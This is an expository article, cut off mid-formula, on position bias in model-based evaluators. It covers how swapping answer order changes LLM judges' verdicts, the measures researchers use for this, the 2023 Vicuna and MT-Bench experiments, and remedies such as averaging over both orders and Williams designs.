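# Position bias in model-based evaluators

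## What a model judge does and how position can bias it

A model judge is a language model or vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) that scores or compares other models' outputs, called candidates. It has position bias if its verdicts depend on where a piece of text appears. A judge may tend to pick whichever of two answers comes first in its prompt, or whichever comes last. It may also treat the opening sentences of a single answer differently from the rest. Papers often use the same terms for these effects, although the effects differ in what the researchers moved and what the judge scored.

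### Why models judge other models

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, long the standard for machine translation and summarisation, score an output by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. They work badly for open-ended answers, since a good answer may share little wording with any reference. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that such metrics often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. Human raters notice these qualities but are slow and expensive. A judge model is cheaper, can work from criteria written for the task, and can explain its verdict.

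The most visible use of model judges is in leaderboards. A benchmark's organisers collect answers from many systems, have a judge compare them, and turn the verdicts into win rates or ranks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) name AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench as examples.

Developers also use judges to clean training data. They train vision-language models partly on image captions that another model wrote, and many of those captions contain mistakes. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) study judges, which they call detectors, that score whether a sentence matches an image. Developers can then keep the captions that score high and drop the rest.

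In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes the training signal. The model being trained produces responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generative judges, which write their score or choice as text, from classifier reward models, which have an added output layer that returns a single number. Comparisons between responses can also serve as rewards, and *EvoRS* (2026) lists winner labels, preference probabilities and win rates among the forms they take.

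How much a biased verdict matters depends on how it is used. A leaderboard averages many verdicts, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. A data filter or a reward uses each verdict separately, so a mistake on one example isn't offset by mistakes on others.

### What the judge reads and returns

A judging prompt normally contains the task, one or more candidates, the criteria, and instructions on how to reply. It sometimes includes a reference answer. The judge returns a score, a ranking, or a choice, often with an explanation.

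Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) print a typical judge prompt in full in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. It gives the judge a news article, followed by Summary A and then Summary B. The judge must say which summary it prefers and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 3, and must choose A or B even when the two seem very close. Other prompts let the judge declare a tie.

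The letters in such a prompt depend on the order of the summaries, regardless of which system wrote them, so the first is always Summary A. A candidate's slot is its position in the prompt, whether first, second or later. Because each label is tied to a slot, swapping the two summaries changes both the slot and the label of each, and a judge that prefers the letter A would look the same as one that prefers whatever it reads first.

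Judging takes three forms:

- In pointwise judging, the judge sees one candidate and scores it alone. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.
- In pairwise judging, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one.
- In listwise judging, the judge sees several candidates at once and ranks them, or picks the best.

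Li and colleagues warn against treating these forms of judging as interchangeable, even though two pointwise scores imply a comparison and a set of comparisons implies a ranking. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then choose the lower-scoring answer when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. A position effect measured in one form of judging therefore needs to be tested again in another.

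### Slots and sentences

Position can bias a judge at two levels. In pairwise and listwise judging, each whole answer has a position among the answers being compared. A preference for earlier positions is called primacy, and a preference for later ones is called recency. Pointwise judging has no positions of this kind because each answer is judged alone.

Even within a single answer, the judge may treat an early sentence differently from a late one. This can happen in two ways.

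Early-sentence bias, a term from Saito and colleagues, is the tendency of a judge scoring individual sentences to mark those from the start of an output as correct whether or not they are. A different effect is the weight of early content, which is how strongly the judge's reading of the start moves its verdict on the whole output. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) looks for an effect of this second kind in judges scoring whole documents. It calls the effect "early-positionality bias", a name easily confused with early-sentence bias.

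A five-sentence caption might open by reporting two dogs on a beach when the photograph shows one. Early-sentence bias makes the judge more likely to accept that sentence and give the caption too high a score. Heavy weight on early content has the opposite effect if the judge notices the extra dog, because the mistake then lowers the score more than it would in sentence five. If the opening sentence is true, both effects raise the score, because the judge readily accepts the sentence and then gives it extra credit in the total.

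A single judge can have both tendencies, and their effects on the overall score can cancel out. Suppose a judge detects an error in the first sentence 40% of the time and deducts 10 points when it does, but detects an error in the last sentence 80% of the time and deducts 5 points. The average loss is 4 points in either position (0.4 × 10 and 0.8 × 5). A researcher who moved the error from the start to the end and recorded only the overall score would find no position effect, even though the judge misses most early errors and deducts twice as much for the ones it detects. To separate the two tendencies, an experiment has to record the judge's verdict on the sentence containing the error as well as the overall score.

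### Position, or what usually stands there

Early sentences also differ from late ones in content. A caption tends to describe the scene in general terms first and the small details later. If a judge gives opening sentences higher scores, the cause may be their position or the plausibility of general statements.

In the caption experiments of Saito and colleagues, position in the prompt cannot directly cause the higher scores for first sentences, because the judge received each sentence alone with the image and had no information about where it had stood in the caption. The higher scores must come from something about the sentences themselves. "Early-sentence bias" is still a fair name for the pattern, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the judge reacts to position.

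Whole answers raise the same problem. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a collection of response pairs for testing reward models, always stores the response that people preferred in the first slot. A judge that always answered "A" would get a perfect score with that order, so they randomised the order for each item. Across the whole set, the first slot then no longer indicates the better response, but the judge still sees each pair in only one order, so the results don't show which verdicts would have changed if the order had been reversed.

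The only way to separate the two explanations is to move the same content to a different position. This is easy with whole answers, because the experimenter can swap them without changing a word. Sentences are harder to move because they may not make sense outside their paragraph. Huang and colleagues insert a specific error at different depths in responses of different lengths. Aksoy and colleagues change the meaning of one sentence in a document, for example by inserting a negation. They then keep *i* sentences before it and *j* after it, and ask the judge to rate, from 0 to 100, how close in meaning this version is to the unaltered one. Comparing the scores for (*i*, *j*) with those for (*j*, *i*) mirrors the position of the altered sentence while keeping the length and the alteration the same.

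Even moving an alteration from the start of a document to the end changes its context slightly, as well as its position. When the neighbouring sentences come from the original document, an alteration at the start is next to the text that followed it, and one at the end is next to the text that came before.

### The swap test and its measures

When a judge compares two whole answers, the standard experiment is the swap test, which presents the same pair twice, in opposite orders, and compares the verdicts. The test needs no human labels. As Zarei and colleagues argue, reversing the order cannot change which summary is better, so a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two presentations. But a judge can also pass the test by picking the worse answer in both orders.

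When the judge sees each pair in both orders and has to choose a winner each time, either the same candidate wins both times, the first slot wins both times, or the second slot does. In the last two cases the preferred candidate has changed, which *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a position flip. The flip rate is the share of pairs where this happens. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses position consistency, the share of pairs where the same candidate wins in both orders. With forced choices, the two measures add up to 100%.

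Net first-slot preference pools the verdicts from both orders and measures how far the first slot's share is from one half. Each candidate appears in each slot equally often, so a judge that ignored position would choose the first slot exactly half the time.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, giving 200 verdicts. It picks the same winner both times in 60 pairs, the first slot both times in 30, and the second slot both times in 10. The 60 consistent pairs give the first slot 60 verdicts, because each winner appears there once. The 30 pairs give it another 60, and the 10 pairs give it none. The first slot therefore gets 120 of 200 verdicts, or 60%, which is 10 percentage points above an even split. If the 30 and 10 were instead 20 and 20, the first slot would get exactly half the verdicts, although the judge would still change its winner with the order in 40 pairs.

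| | Uneven flips | Even flips |
|---|---|---|
| Same candidate wins in both orders | 60 | 60 |
| First slot wins twice | 30 | 20 |
| Second slot wins twice | 10 | 20 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Position consistency | 60% | 60% |
| First-slot verdicts, out of 200 | 120 | 100 |
| Net first-slot preference | 10 points | 0 |

The flip rate is the sum of the two kinds of flip, and the net preference is half their difference. The net preference therefore cannot exceed half the flip rate, but it can be zero at any flip rate. A judge with no net preference for either slot may still change its verdicts when the answers are swapped. The flip rate alone does not show which slot the judge favors.

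Both numbers matter in practice. Say the 100 pairs come from two systems, and each system wins 30 of the 60 consistent pairs. With uneven flips, whichever system the organisers always place first wins 60 to 40. With even flips, the result is 50 to 50 in either order, so the order doesn't affect the leaderboard. But 40 of the 100 individual verdicts still depend on the order, and anyone who used them to choose training examples would be choosing partly by position.

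Published figures for the direction of the bias need some care because their scales differ. Norman and colleagues report the absolute distance from one half, which drops the direction, so the judge with uneven flips would get 0.10. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, score a first-slot verdict as +1, a second-slot verdict as −1 and a tie as 0, then take the mean, which gives the same judge +0.20. Shi and colleagues use a longer formula for what they call preference fairness, in which negative numbers mean primacy. With forced choices, it reduces to second-slot flips minus first-slot flips, divided by the number of pairs, so the judge gets −0.20.

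Ties also complicate the flip rate, because a judge may choose a candidate in one order and declare a tie in the other. Zarei and colleagues count these cases separately from strict reversals, and also report the total. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a single "inconsistency rate", which covers every pair where swapping the order changes the preferred candidate or changes the verdict to or from a tie. For the same verdicts, a rate that includes ties in only one order will be higher than one that leaves them out.

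Chance can also produce flips. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that judges sometimes change their verdicts on identical prompts even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Suppose a judge decides 20 of the 100 pairs firmly and picks at random, with equal odds each time, on the other 80. Its two picks for a pair land on the same slot half the time, which gives 40 flips on average, 20 for each slot. This matches the even column of the table without any effect of position. Chance is much less likely to produce the uneven column, since random picks would split 40 flips at least as unevenly as 30 to 10 only about twice in a thousand tries.

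Repeating the same order as well as testing the opposite one helps separate position bias from a judge's random variation. Shi and colleagues ran a sample of their prompts three times unchanged and recorded how often the judge gave its most frequent answer, a figure they call repetition stability. If verdicts change more often when the order is reversed than in such reruns, the excess can be attributed to order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) unhelpfully uses "flip rate" for the instability across reruns of a single prompt, in which the order stays the same.

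## The 2023 experiments that swapped two answers

When the chatbot Vicuna-13B appeared in early 2023, its makers rated it by having GPT-4 score its answers alongside those of other systems. Other groups soon adopted the method. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* by changing only the order of the two answers. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions when its answers came second, but on only 2 when they came first.

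### Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT

The 80 questions and the prompt came from the Vicuna team. The prompt gives the question, then the two responses, labeled Assistant 1 and Assistant 2. It instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to give each response an overall score from 1 to 10. The judge writes both scores before explaining them. The prompt also instructs the judge not to let the order of the responses affect its judgment, but the order still affected the scores.

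GPT-4 and ChatGPT each judged two match-ups in both orders: Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT, and Vicuna-13B against Alpaca-13B, a weaker model.

| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna-13B wins when first | Vicuna-13B wins when second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
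| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

The conflict rate here includes changes to and from ties.

GPT-4 tended to favour the answer shown first, and ChatGPT the one shown second. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat Alpaca-13B on 74 of the 80 questions in each order, but four outcomes changed when the answers were swapped.

Swapping the answers changed both judges' verdicts less often on the Alpaca-13B pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference in quality between those answers was too large for the bias to overturn. When they grouped the examples by the gap between the two scores, GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on order for gaps of one point or less and were fairly stable for gaps of three points or more. This is partly arithmetic, because one extra point for an answer's position can erase a one-point lead but not a three-point lead. The pattern is a problem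 for leaderboards, which most need a judge to separate systems of similar quality.

### Three remedies and what each one added

The first remedy is to have the model write its explanation before its scores. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so an explanation that follows a score cannot have influenced that score. Wang and colleagues also sampled several explanations, each with its own scores, and averaged the scores.

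The second remedy runs the judge in both orders and averages all the scores each answer receives.

The third method uses human annotators for uncertain cases. Sampling three judgments in each answer order gives six outcomes per question, each a win, a tie or a loss. The team computed the entropy of these outcomes, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of each outcome. Entropy is zero when all six agree and rises as they split. The team sent the 16 questions with the highest entropy, 20% of the 80, to the annotators.

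To measure the gains, three team members independently marked each pair of ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B answers as a win, tie or loss, and the team treated the majority verdict as correct. For methods that evaluate the answers in only one order, the team chose the order at random and averaged the results of 100 runs.

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 cost | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
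| Scores first, then explanation | 52.7% | $2.00 | 44.4% | $0.10 |
| One explanation, then scores | 56.5% | $2.00 | 52.6% | $0.10 |
| Three explanations, one order | 58.7% | $3.19 | 53.2% | $0.17 |
| Six explanations, one order | 60.9% | $6.38 | 55.6% | $0.34 |
| Three explanations in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 | 58.7% | $0.34 |
| The same, with 20% sent to people | 73.8% | $23.10 | 71.3% | $18.30 |

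Together, the first two remedies raised GPT-4's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points and ChatGPT's by 14.3. Most of the gain came from the explanations. The fair test of swapping compares six explanations in one order with three in each order, since the two cost the same. In that comparison, swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4, or about one of the 80 questions, and 3.1 points for ChatGPT, or two or three questions. These gains are too small to show how much swapping helps.

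Writing the explanation first also made ChatGPT less sensitive to order. With three explanations, its conflict rate on the ChatGPT pairs fell from 82.5% to 35.0%. When the prompt asked ChatGPT to name the better assistant or answer "Same", without scores, its conflict rate started lower, at 50.0% before any correction, but fell only to 42.5% with three explanations.

The gain from human help is overstated because the human verdict on the 16 selected questions is the annotators' majority, which is also the answer key, so those questions are automatically scored as correct. For GPT-4, the rise from 62.5% to 73.8% means nine more correct verdicts. Sixteen questions picked at random would have contained about six errors, so selecting by entropy found about 50% more errors than chance. The final accuracies are close to the 71.7% that single annotators averaged against the majority, although each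 annotator's own vote helped form that majority.

### Three judges on MT-Bench

Soon afterwards, the group behind Vicuna introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). To measure position bias, they called GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, twice on the first turn of each question and had judges compare the two answers. Even people sometimes could not tell which answer was better. This made the test hard, because position can most easily sway a judge that has little else to go on.

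The default prompt asks the judge for a short explanation and then a verdict for Assistant A, Assistant B or a tie. It tells the judge not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. A second version renamed the assistants, and a third added three worked examples of good judgments: a win for A, a win for B and a tie.

| Judge | Prompt | Consistent | Favoured first | Favoured second |
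|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | Renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude-v1 | With examples | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | With examples | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | Default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | With examples | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

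The remaining few percent are replies in the wrong format.

Renaming the assistants helps show whether an evaluator favours a slot or the label attached to it. The change hardly affected GPT-4's judgments. Claude-v1 favoured the first slot on 75.0% of questions before the renaming, but afterwards it favoured the second slot more often than the first. Much of its apparent preference for the first slot was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A".

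ChatGPT strongly favoured the second slot in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but the same family of model, GPT-3.5, favoured the first in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Asking for scores doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-3.5 still favoured the first slot, by 33.8% to 11.2%, when Zheng and colleagues asked it for two scores. The studies also used different answers and worded the rest of the prompt differently, and neither paper isolates the cause. The worked examples moved GPT-3.5's preference to the second slot even though the answers stayed the same. A statement such as "GPT-3.5 prefers the first answer" therefore holds only for a given prompt and set of answers.

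The warning about order seems to have done little here too. A shorter prompt that dropped both the warning and the request for an explanation lowered GPT-4's consistency only from 65.0% to 62.5%, and Claude-v1's from 23.8% to 22.5%. GPT-3.5's consistency fell more, from 46.2% to 38.8%.

GPT-4's verdicts were more consistent when the two answers came from models further apart in ability. Consistency was 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 98.8% against LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training. It also varied by subject, at 86% for maths and coding pairs but only 42% for writing pairs and 36% for humanities pairs. High consistency in maths doesn't prove good judging, since the same paper shows judges confidently accepting wrong solutions.

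Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency by 12.5 points, but its agreement with human votes stayed about the same, and the longer prompts cost four times as much. Zheng and colleagues kept the plain prompt and instead called the judge with the answers in both orders, counting a win only if the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise. They also mention a cheaper option for large sets of comparisons, which is to assign the order at random.

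### What averaging over both orders does

A small model shows how judging in both orders works. Let *d* be how much better the judge finds answer A than answer B, and let *b* be the advantage it gives the answer shown first. The logistic function, *s*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. A wins with probability *s*(*d* + *b*) when it is shown first, and with probability *s*(*d* − *b*) when B is shown first, because B then gets the advantage. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to language-model judges and traces it to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work on order effects in paired comparisons.

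Suppose A is slightly better, with *d* = 0.5, and the judge leans clearly towards the first slot, with *b* = 1.

| | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|
| A first: *s*(1.5) | 0.82 |
| B first: *s*(−0.5) | 0.38 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.60 |
| No position bias: *s*(0.5) | 0.62 |

When the answers are shown in only one order, the slot decides which is favoured. Averaging the two orders puts A ahead, as it should, whatever the size of the bias. A's average exceeds one half exactly when *s*(*d* + *b*) is greater than 1 − *s*(*d* − *b*). The right-hand side equals *s*(*b* − *d*), and *s* is strictly increasing, so the condition reduces to *d* + *b* > *b* − *d*, or *d* > 0.

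A's lead shrinks from 0.62 to 0.60 because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so the first slot raises A's chance of being picked by less than the second slot lowers it. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this effect. Let *D* be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. In the model, *D* = tanh(*b*/2). Near equal quality, averaging the two orders multiplies the judge's response to a quality difference by 1 − *D*², measured in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With *b* = 1, the factor is 0.79. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, *D* is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36.

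Liu and colleagues found the same shrinkage in real verdicts. After averaging over both orders, the judge Llama-4-Scout's measured sensitivity to quality was 54% of its value in a fit with an explicit position term. For gemma-3n-E4B it was 71%. The median over 15 judges was 93%, so the loss was small for most of them.

Averaging the log-odds avoids the loss. The logistic function turns log-odds into probabilities, so the log-odds in the two orders are *d* + *b* and *d* − *b*, and their mean is *d*. In the example they are 1.5 and −0.5, and their mean of 0.5 converts to the unbiased probability, 0.62. This works even if *b* changes from question to question, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair.

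*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) applies this arithmetic to an evaluator that returns a number, positive when it prefers the first reply. Half the difference between the scores in the two orders gives the content part, which corresponds to *d*, and half their sum gives the order part, which corresponds to *b*. The first version of the paper reported 94.9% accuracy on a test that always put the preferred reply first. Rerunning the test in both orders showed that most of this accuracy had measured the order. The evaluator chose whichever reply came first on 75.8% of pairs, and the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part.

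Log-odds averaging requires the judge's probabilities. A judge that returns only a verdict gives 0 or 1, and neither has finite log-odds. With such a judge, one can either average the verdicts and accept the shrinkage, or estimate *b* from many comparisons and remove it. The shrinkage can complicate rankings, which are usually computed from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each system one score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds of a win. With *b* = 1, averaging shrinks a true difference of 0.5 to about 0.40, a loss of a fifth, and a difference of 3 to about 2.6, a loss of an eighth. Cai and colleagues point out that because the loss is uneven, the averaged verdicts generally fit no single set of scores.

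Estimating *b* can also save calls, since judging every pair twice doubles the number needed. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) questions whether this is the best use of calls and proposes adding a bias term to the Bradley–Terry model, set from the judge's average preference for the first slot. Cai and colleagues show which sets of comparisons allow such an estimate. In principle, one pair judged in both orders is enough, provided the comparisons link all the systems. Three comparisons arranged in a circle, with A shown before B, B before C, and C before A, are also enough, because the quality differences around the circle add up to zero and the three log-odds therefore add up to 3*b*. In practice, a reliable estimate takes far more verdicts and assumes that *b* is the same for every pair.

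### When the bias does not cancel

The calculation works because A and B gain equally from appearing first. If A instead gains *b*₁ and B gains *b*₂, the log-odds of a win for A are *d* + *b*₁ when A is first and *d* − *b*₂ when B is first. Their mean is *d* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/2, so half the difference between the two gains remains in the result.

If the first slot helps one answer more than the other, averaging the two orders can favor the worse answer. Suppose A is better by 0.5 in log-odds but gains only 0.2 from the first slot, while B gains 1.8, perhaps because B is much longer and the judge rewards length more in the answer it reads first. A wins with probability 0.67 when first and 0.21 when second, which averages to 0.44, so B comes out ahead. Averaging the log-odds instead gives A 0.43, so B still wins. The swap test can't reveal the problem because it gives only two numbers for three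 unknowns (the quality gap and each answer's gain from the first slot). Separating them takes more comparisons, for instance with answers of different lengths or with other opponents.

Swapping the answers does not remove a judge's preference for long answers, because the judge favours the long answer in either slot. That preference becomes part of *d*, as does a preference for answers from the judge's own model family. Averaging removes the effect of the slot, but the resulting judgement may still be wrong.

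One constant *b* per judge captures much of the effect of order, though order may also have smaller effects that depend on the candidate. Liu and colleagues fitted such a constant on four datasets and reduced the error in predicting unseen verdicts, measured by log loss, by 14–23%. Terms for length or model family alone helped much less.

Removing the bias also does not guarantee better agreement with people. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) showed the same limit when it varied the order of the score options in a grading rubric instead of the order of two answers. Balancing the option orders detectably improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, and these involved the judges with the strongest bias.

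### What is lost when a flip becomes a tie

The rule that a win must hold in both orders is easy to apply because it needs no probabilities. Under the model above, with *d* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and independent verdicts in the two orders, A wins both times in 31% of cases and B in 11%, and the remaining 58% become ties. Without any bias, random variation alone would still produce ties in 47% of cases.

A wins 73% of the decided cases, whatever the value of *b*. The odds of A winning twice against B winning twice are e^(*d*+*b*) × e^(*d*−*b*) = e^(2*d*), so A's share is *s*(2*d*). The rule removes the slot preference exactly, but it leaves some pairs undecided. It also raises A's share above the 62% it would win in single unbiased verdicts, because it keeps only the cases where two verdicts agree. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 60%, the same as the average over both orders.

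A tie of this kind can mean that the answers are equally good, or that one is better by too little to outweigh the position bias. In the example, the most likely result is that the judge picks the first answer both times, which the rule counts as a tie. The judge's probabilities for the same two prompts, 0.82 and 0.38, show that it prefers A, but the tie discards that information.

The undecided pairs are not a random sample either. Verdicts flip most often when the answers are close, so leaving these pairs out makes a judge look better. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes 64% of the time when inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, and 87% when they dropped all ties. For Claude-v1 the figures were 53% and 84%. The two judges look almost equal on the second measure, but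 it covers 1,944 votes for GPT-4 and only 1,475 for Claude-v1. Some of the missing votes were ties by the human voters, but those affect both judges alike, so the difference in coverage comes from the judges' own verdicts.

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, make the same objection for judges of image edits, where swapping reversed up to 60.9% of verdicts. They argue that the rule filters out unstable pairs without resolving them. A more lenient version keeps the winner when the judge declares a tie in only one order, but it doesn't help with pairs where the winner reverses.

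A judge that always answered "Equal" would be perfectly consistent, so Zarei and colleagues also report winner coverage, the share of pairs on which the judge names the same winner in both orders. Such a judge would have a winner coverage of zero.

### More than two candidates

Two candidates can appear in only two orders, but *K* candidates in one prompt can appear in *K*! orders, which is 24 for four candidates and more than 3.6 million for ten. Judging each pair separately in both orders takes *K*(*K* − 1) calls, which is 12 for four candidates and 90 for ten.

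The usual shortcut is rotation, which moves the first candidate to the end and repeats until every candidate has appeared in every slot once. This takes only *K* calls and cancels any preference for a particular slot. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows effects that rotation does not cancel. The table lists the four rotations of A, B, C and D beside four orders from a Williams design, which statisticians developed for experiments in which the order of treatments matters.

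| Rotations | Williams orders |
|---|---|
| A B C D | A B D C |
| B C D A | B C A D |
| C D A B | C D B A |
| D A B C | D A C B |

In the rotations, A comes before B three times out of four, as does B before C, C before D, and D before A. If the first candidate in each of these pairs benefits from being read before the second, rotation doesn't cancel those benefits. Yuan and Yuan call such patterns precedence cycles. The Williams orders also put every candidate in every slot once, but they include the reverse of each order, so every candidate comes before every other exactly half the time. They take *K* calls when *K* is even, the same as rotation, and 2*K* when *K* is odd.

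Yuan and Yuan had five open models judge 500 sets of four answers from RewardBench 2 in all 24 orders. They then calculated how much of the variation due to order would remain after averaging over only four orders. Four random orders would leave 21.7%. Depending on the judge, rotation would leave between 6.0% and 10.8%, and the Williams orders between 3.3% and 7.7%.

Accuracy depended much more on using several orders than on which orders were used. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right answer 49.1% of the time in a single order, 58.4% when averaged over an order and its reverse, 61.9% over four rotations and 62.0% over four Williams orders. Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger judge, had less room to improve and went from 83.9% to 85.2%, 86.8% and 87.8% across the same four setups.

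Rotation's second drawback is that a developer who tests a judge by comparing its verdicts across rotations cannot detect precedence cycles, because they have the same effect in every rotation. The judge can pass this test and still change its verdict in an order that isn't one of the rotations. Greater stability also does not always bring greater accuracy. On the sets where Llama-3.1-8B's choice depended on order, its averaged verdict changed with the starting order 19.7% of the time with Williams orders, down from 23.5%, but its accuracy rose by only 0.06 percentage points.

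## How the bias differs between judges, in text and in vision

The 2023 experiments tested two or three judges each, and their results conflicted on which slot GPT-3.5 favoured. Shi and colleagues ran the swap test on 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, using 22 tasks and answers from about 40 models. They counted more than 150,000 judgments, and published the conference version in December 2025.

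Eight of the tasks are MT-Bench's question categories, and the other 14 come from DevBench, a software development benchmark. The judges compared each model's answer with Vicuna-13B's on MT-Bench and with a human's on DevBench. Each judge saw 2,400 MT-Bench pairs and 1,120 DevBench pairs in both orders. Judges had to pick a winner on MT-Bench but could declare a tie on DevBench.

### Three measures of a judge

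Repetition stability measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when an identical prompt is rerun. If a judge evaluates a prompt *m* times and gives its most frequent verdict *c* times, its stability on that prompt is *c*/*m*. The reported score is the average over all sampled prompts. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.95 or more on both benchmarks with three runs at temperature 1, which leaves some randomness in the output.

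A judge that chose at random between two options would still average 0.75 on this scale over three runs, because all three choices would match a quarter of the time and two of the three would match otherwise. A judge would score 0.96 if it chose at random on 16% of prompts and always repeated its choice on the rest.

Position consistency, the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders, also counts pairs that the judge calls a tie both times.

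Preference fairness measures the direction of the remaining cases. Let *F* be the number of pairs where the judge leaned to the first slot and *S* the number where it leaned to the second. A tie in one order and a winner in the other counts as a lean towards the winner's slot. The raw score is

*S* × *S*/(*S* + *F*) − *F* × *F*/(*S* + *F*),

which Shi and colleagues rescale to run from −1 (always the first slot) to +1 (always the second). Over a common denominator, the numerator is *S*² − *F*², or (*S* − *F*)(*S* + *F*), so the raw score is just *S* − *F* and the rescaled score is (*S* − *F*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs.

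The published figures are therefore enough to calculate the rate of each kind of flip. Claude 3 Haiku had a consistency of 0.23 on DevBench and a fairness score of +0.75, so the two kinds of flip add up to 77% of pairs and differ by 75 points. It chose the second slot in both orders for about 76% of pairs and the first slot for about 1%. Random variation would not produce such an uneven split.

### Which way the 15 judges leaned

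On MT-Bench, consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The range was wider on DevBench, from 0.23 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for Llama-3.3-70B. Gemini 1.5 Flash has no meaningful result on DevBench because 96% of its replies there were unusable.

Some judges favoured the same slot on both benchmarks. GPT-4o favoured the first, scoring −0.12 on each, and the three Claude 3 models favoured the second. Their predecessor Claude-v1 had favoured the first in 2023, though largely because it preferred the name "Assistant A".

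Other judges favoured different slots on different benchmarks. Shi and colleagues point to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which leaned towards the second slot on MT-Bench and the first on DevBench, although three of those four scores are close to zero. GPT-4 had almost no preference on MT-Bench, where it scored +0.02, with about 10% of pairs going to the second slot and 8% to the first. On DevBench it clearly preferred the first slot, which took 15% of pairs, compared with 2% for the second. Gemini 1.0 Pro shifted more, with flips that favoured the second slot by roughly 37% to 6% on MT-Bench and the first by roughly 20% to 15% on DevBench.

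It's hard to say what caused these changes, since the two benchmarks differ in their questions, the opponent and whether the judge could declare a tie.

Shi and colleagues also asked four judges to pick the best of three answers, rotating the answers so that each appeared once in every position. They counted a judge as consistent only when it picked the same answer in all three orders. Consistency fell from 0.76 on pairs to 0.68 on three answers for GPT-4o, from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some decline is inevitable, because a judge choosing at random would be consistent half the time with two answers but only one time in nine with three.

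For comparisons of three answers, Shi and colleagues count a choice of the first slot as primacy and a choice of either later slot as recency. A judge with no slot preference would pick a later slot twice as often as the first, which may explain part of the apparent recency in the direction scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (+0.17), GPT-4o (+0.18) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (+0.33).

### The quality gap and other predictors

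Shi and colleagues looked for variables that predict the bias by fitting regressions that add or drop one variable at a time, keeping a variable if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for the extra complexity. They chose the variables after collecting the judgments. The judge's model family, the identity of the answering model and the task all helped predict both consistency and direction. Answer length helped slightly in predicting direction, while question length and total prompt length did not help.

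The strongest pattern involves the difference in quality between the answers. Shi and colleagues measure it from the judge's own verdicts. For *p* candidates and *n* comparisons, a model's win rate is

[wins in every order + (consistent ties + inconsistent verdicts)/*p*]/*n*,

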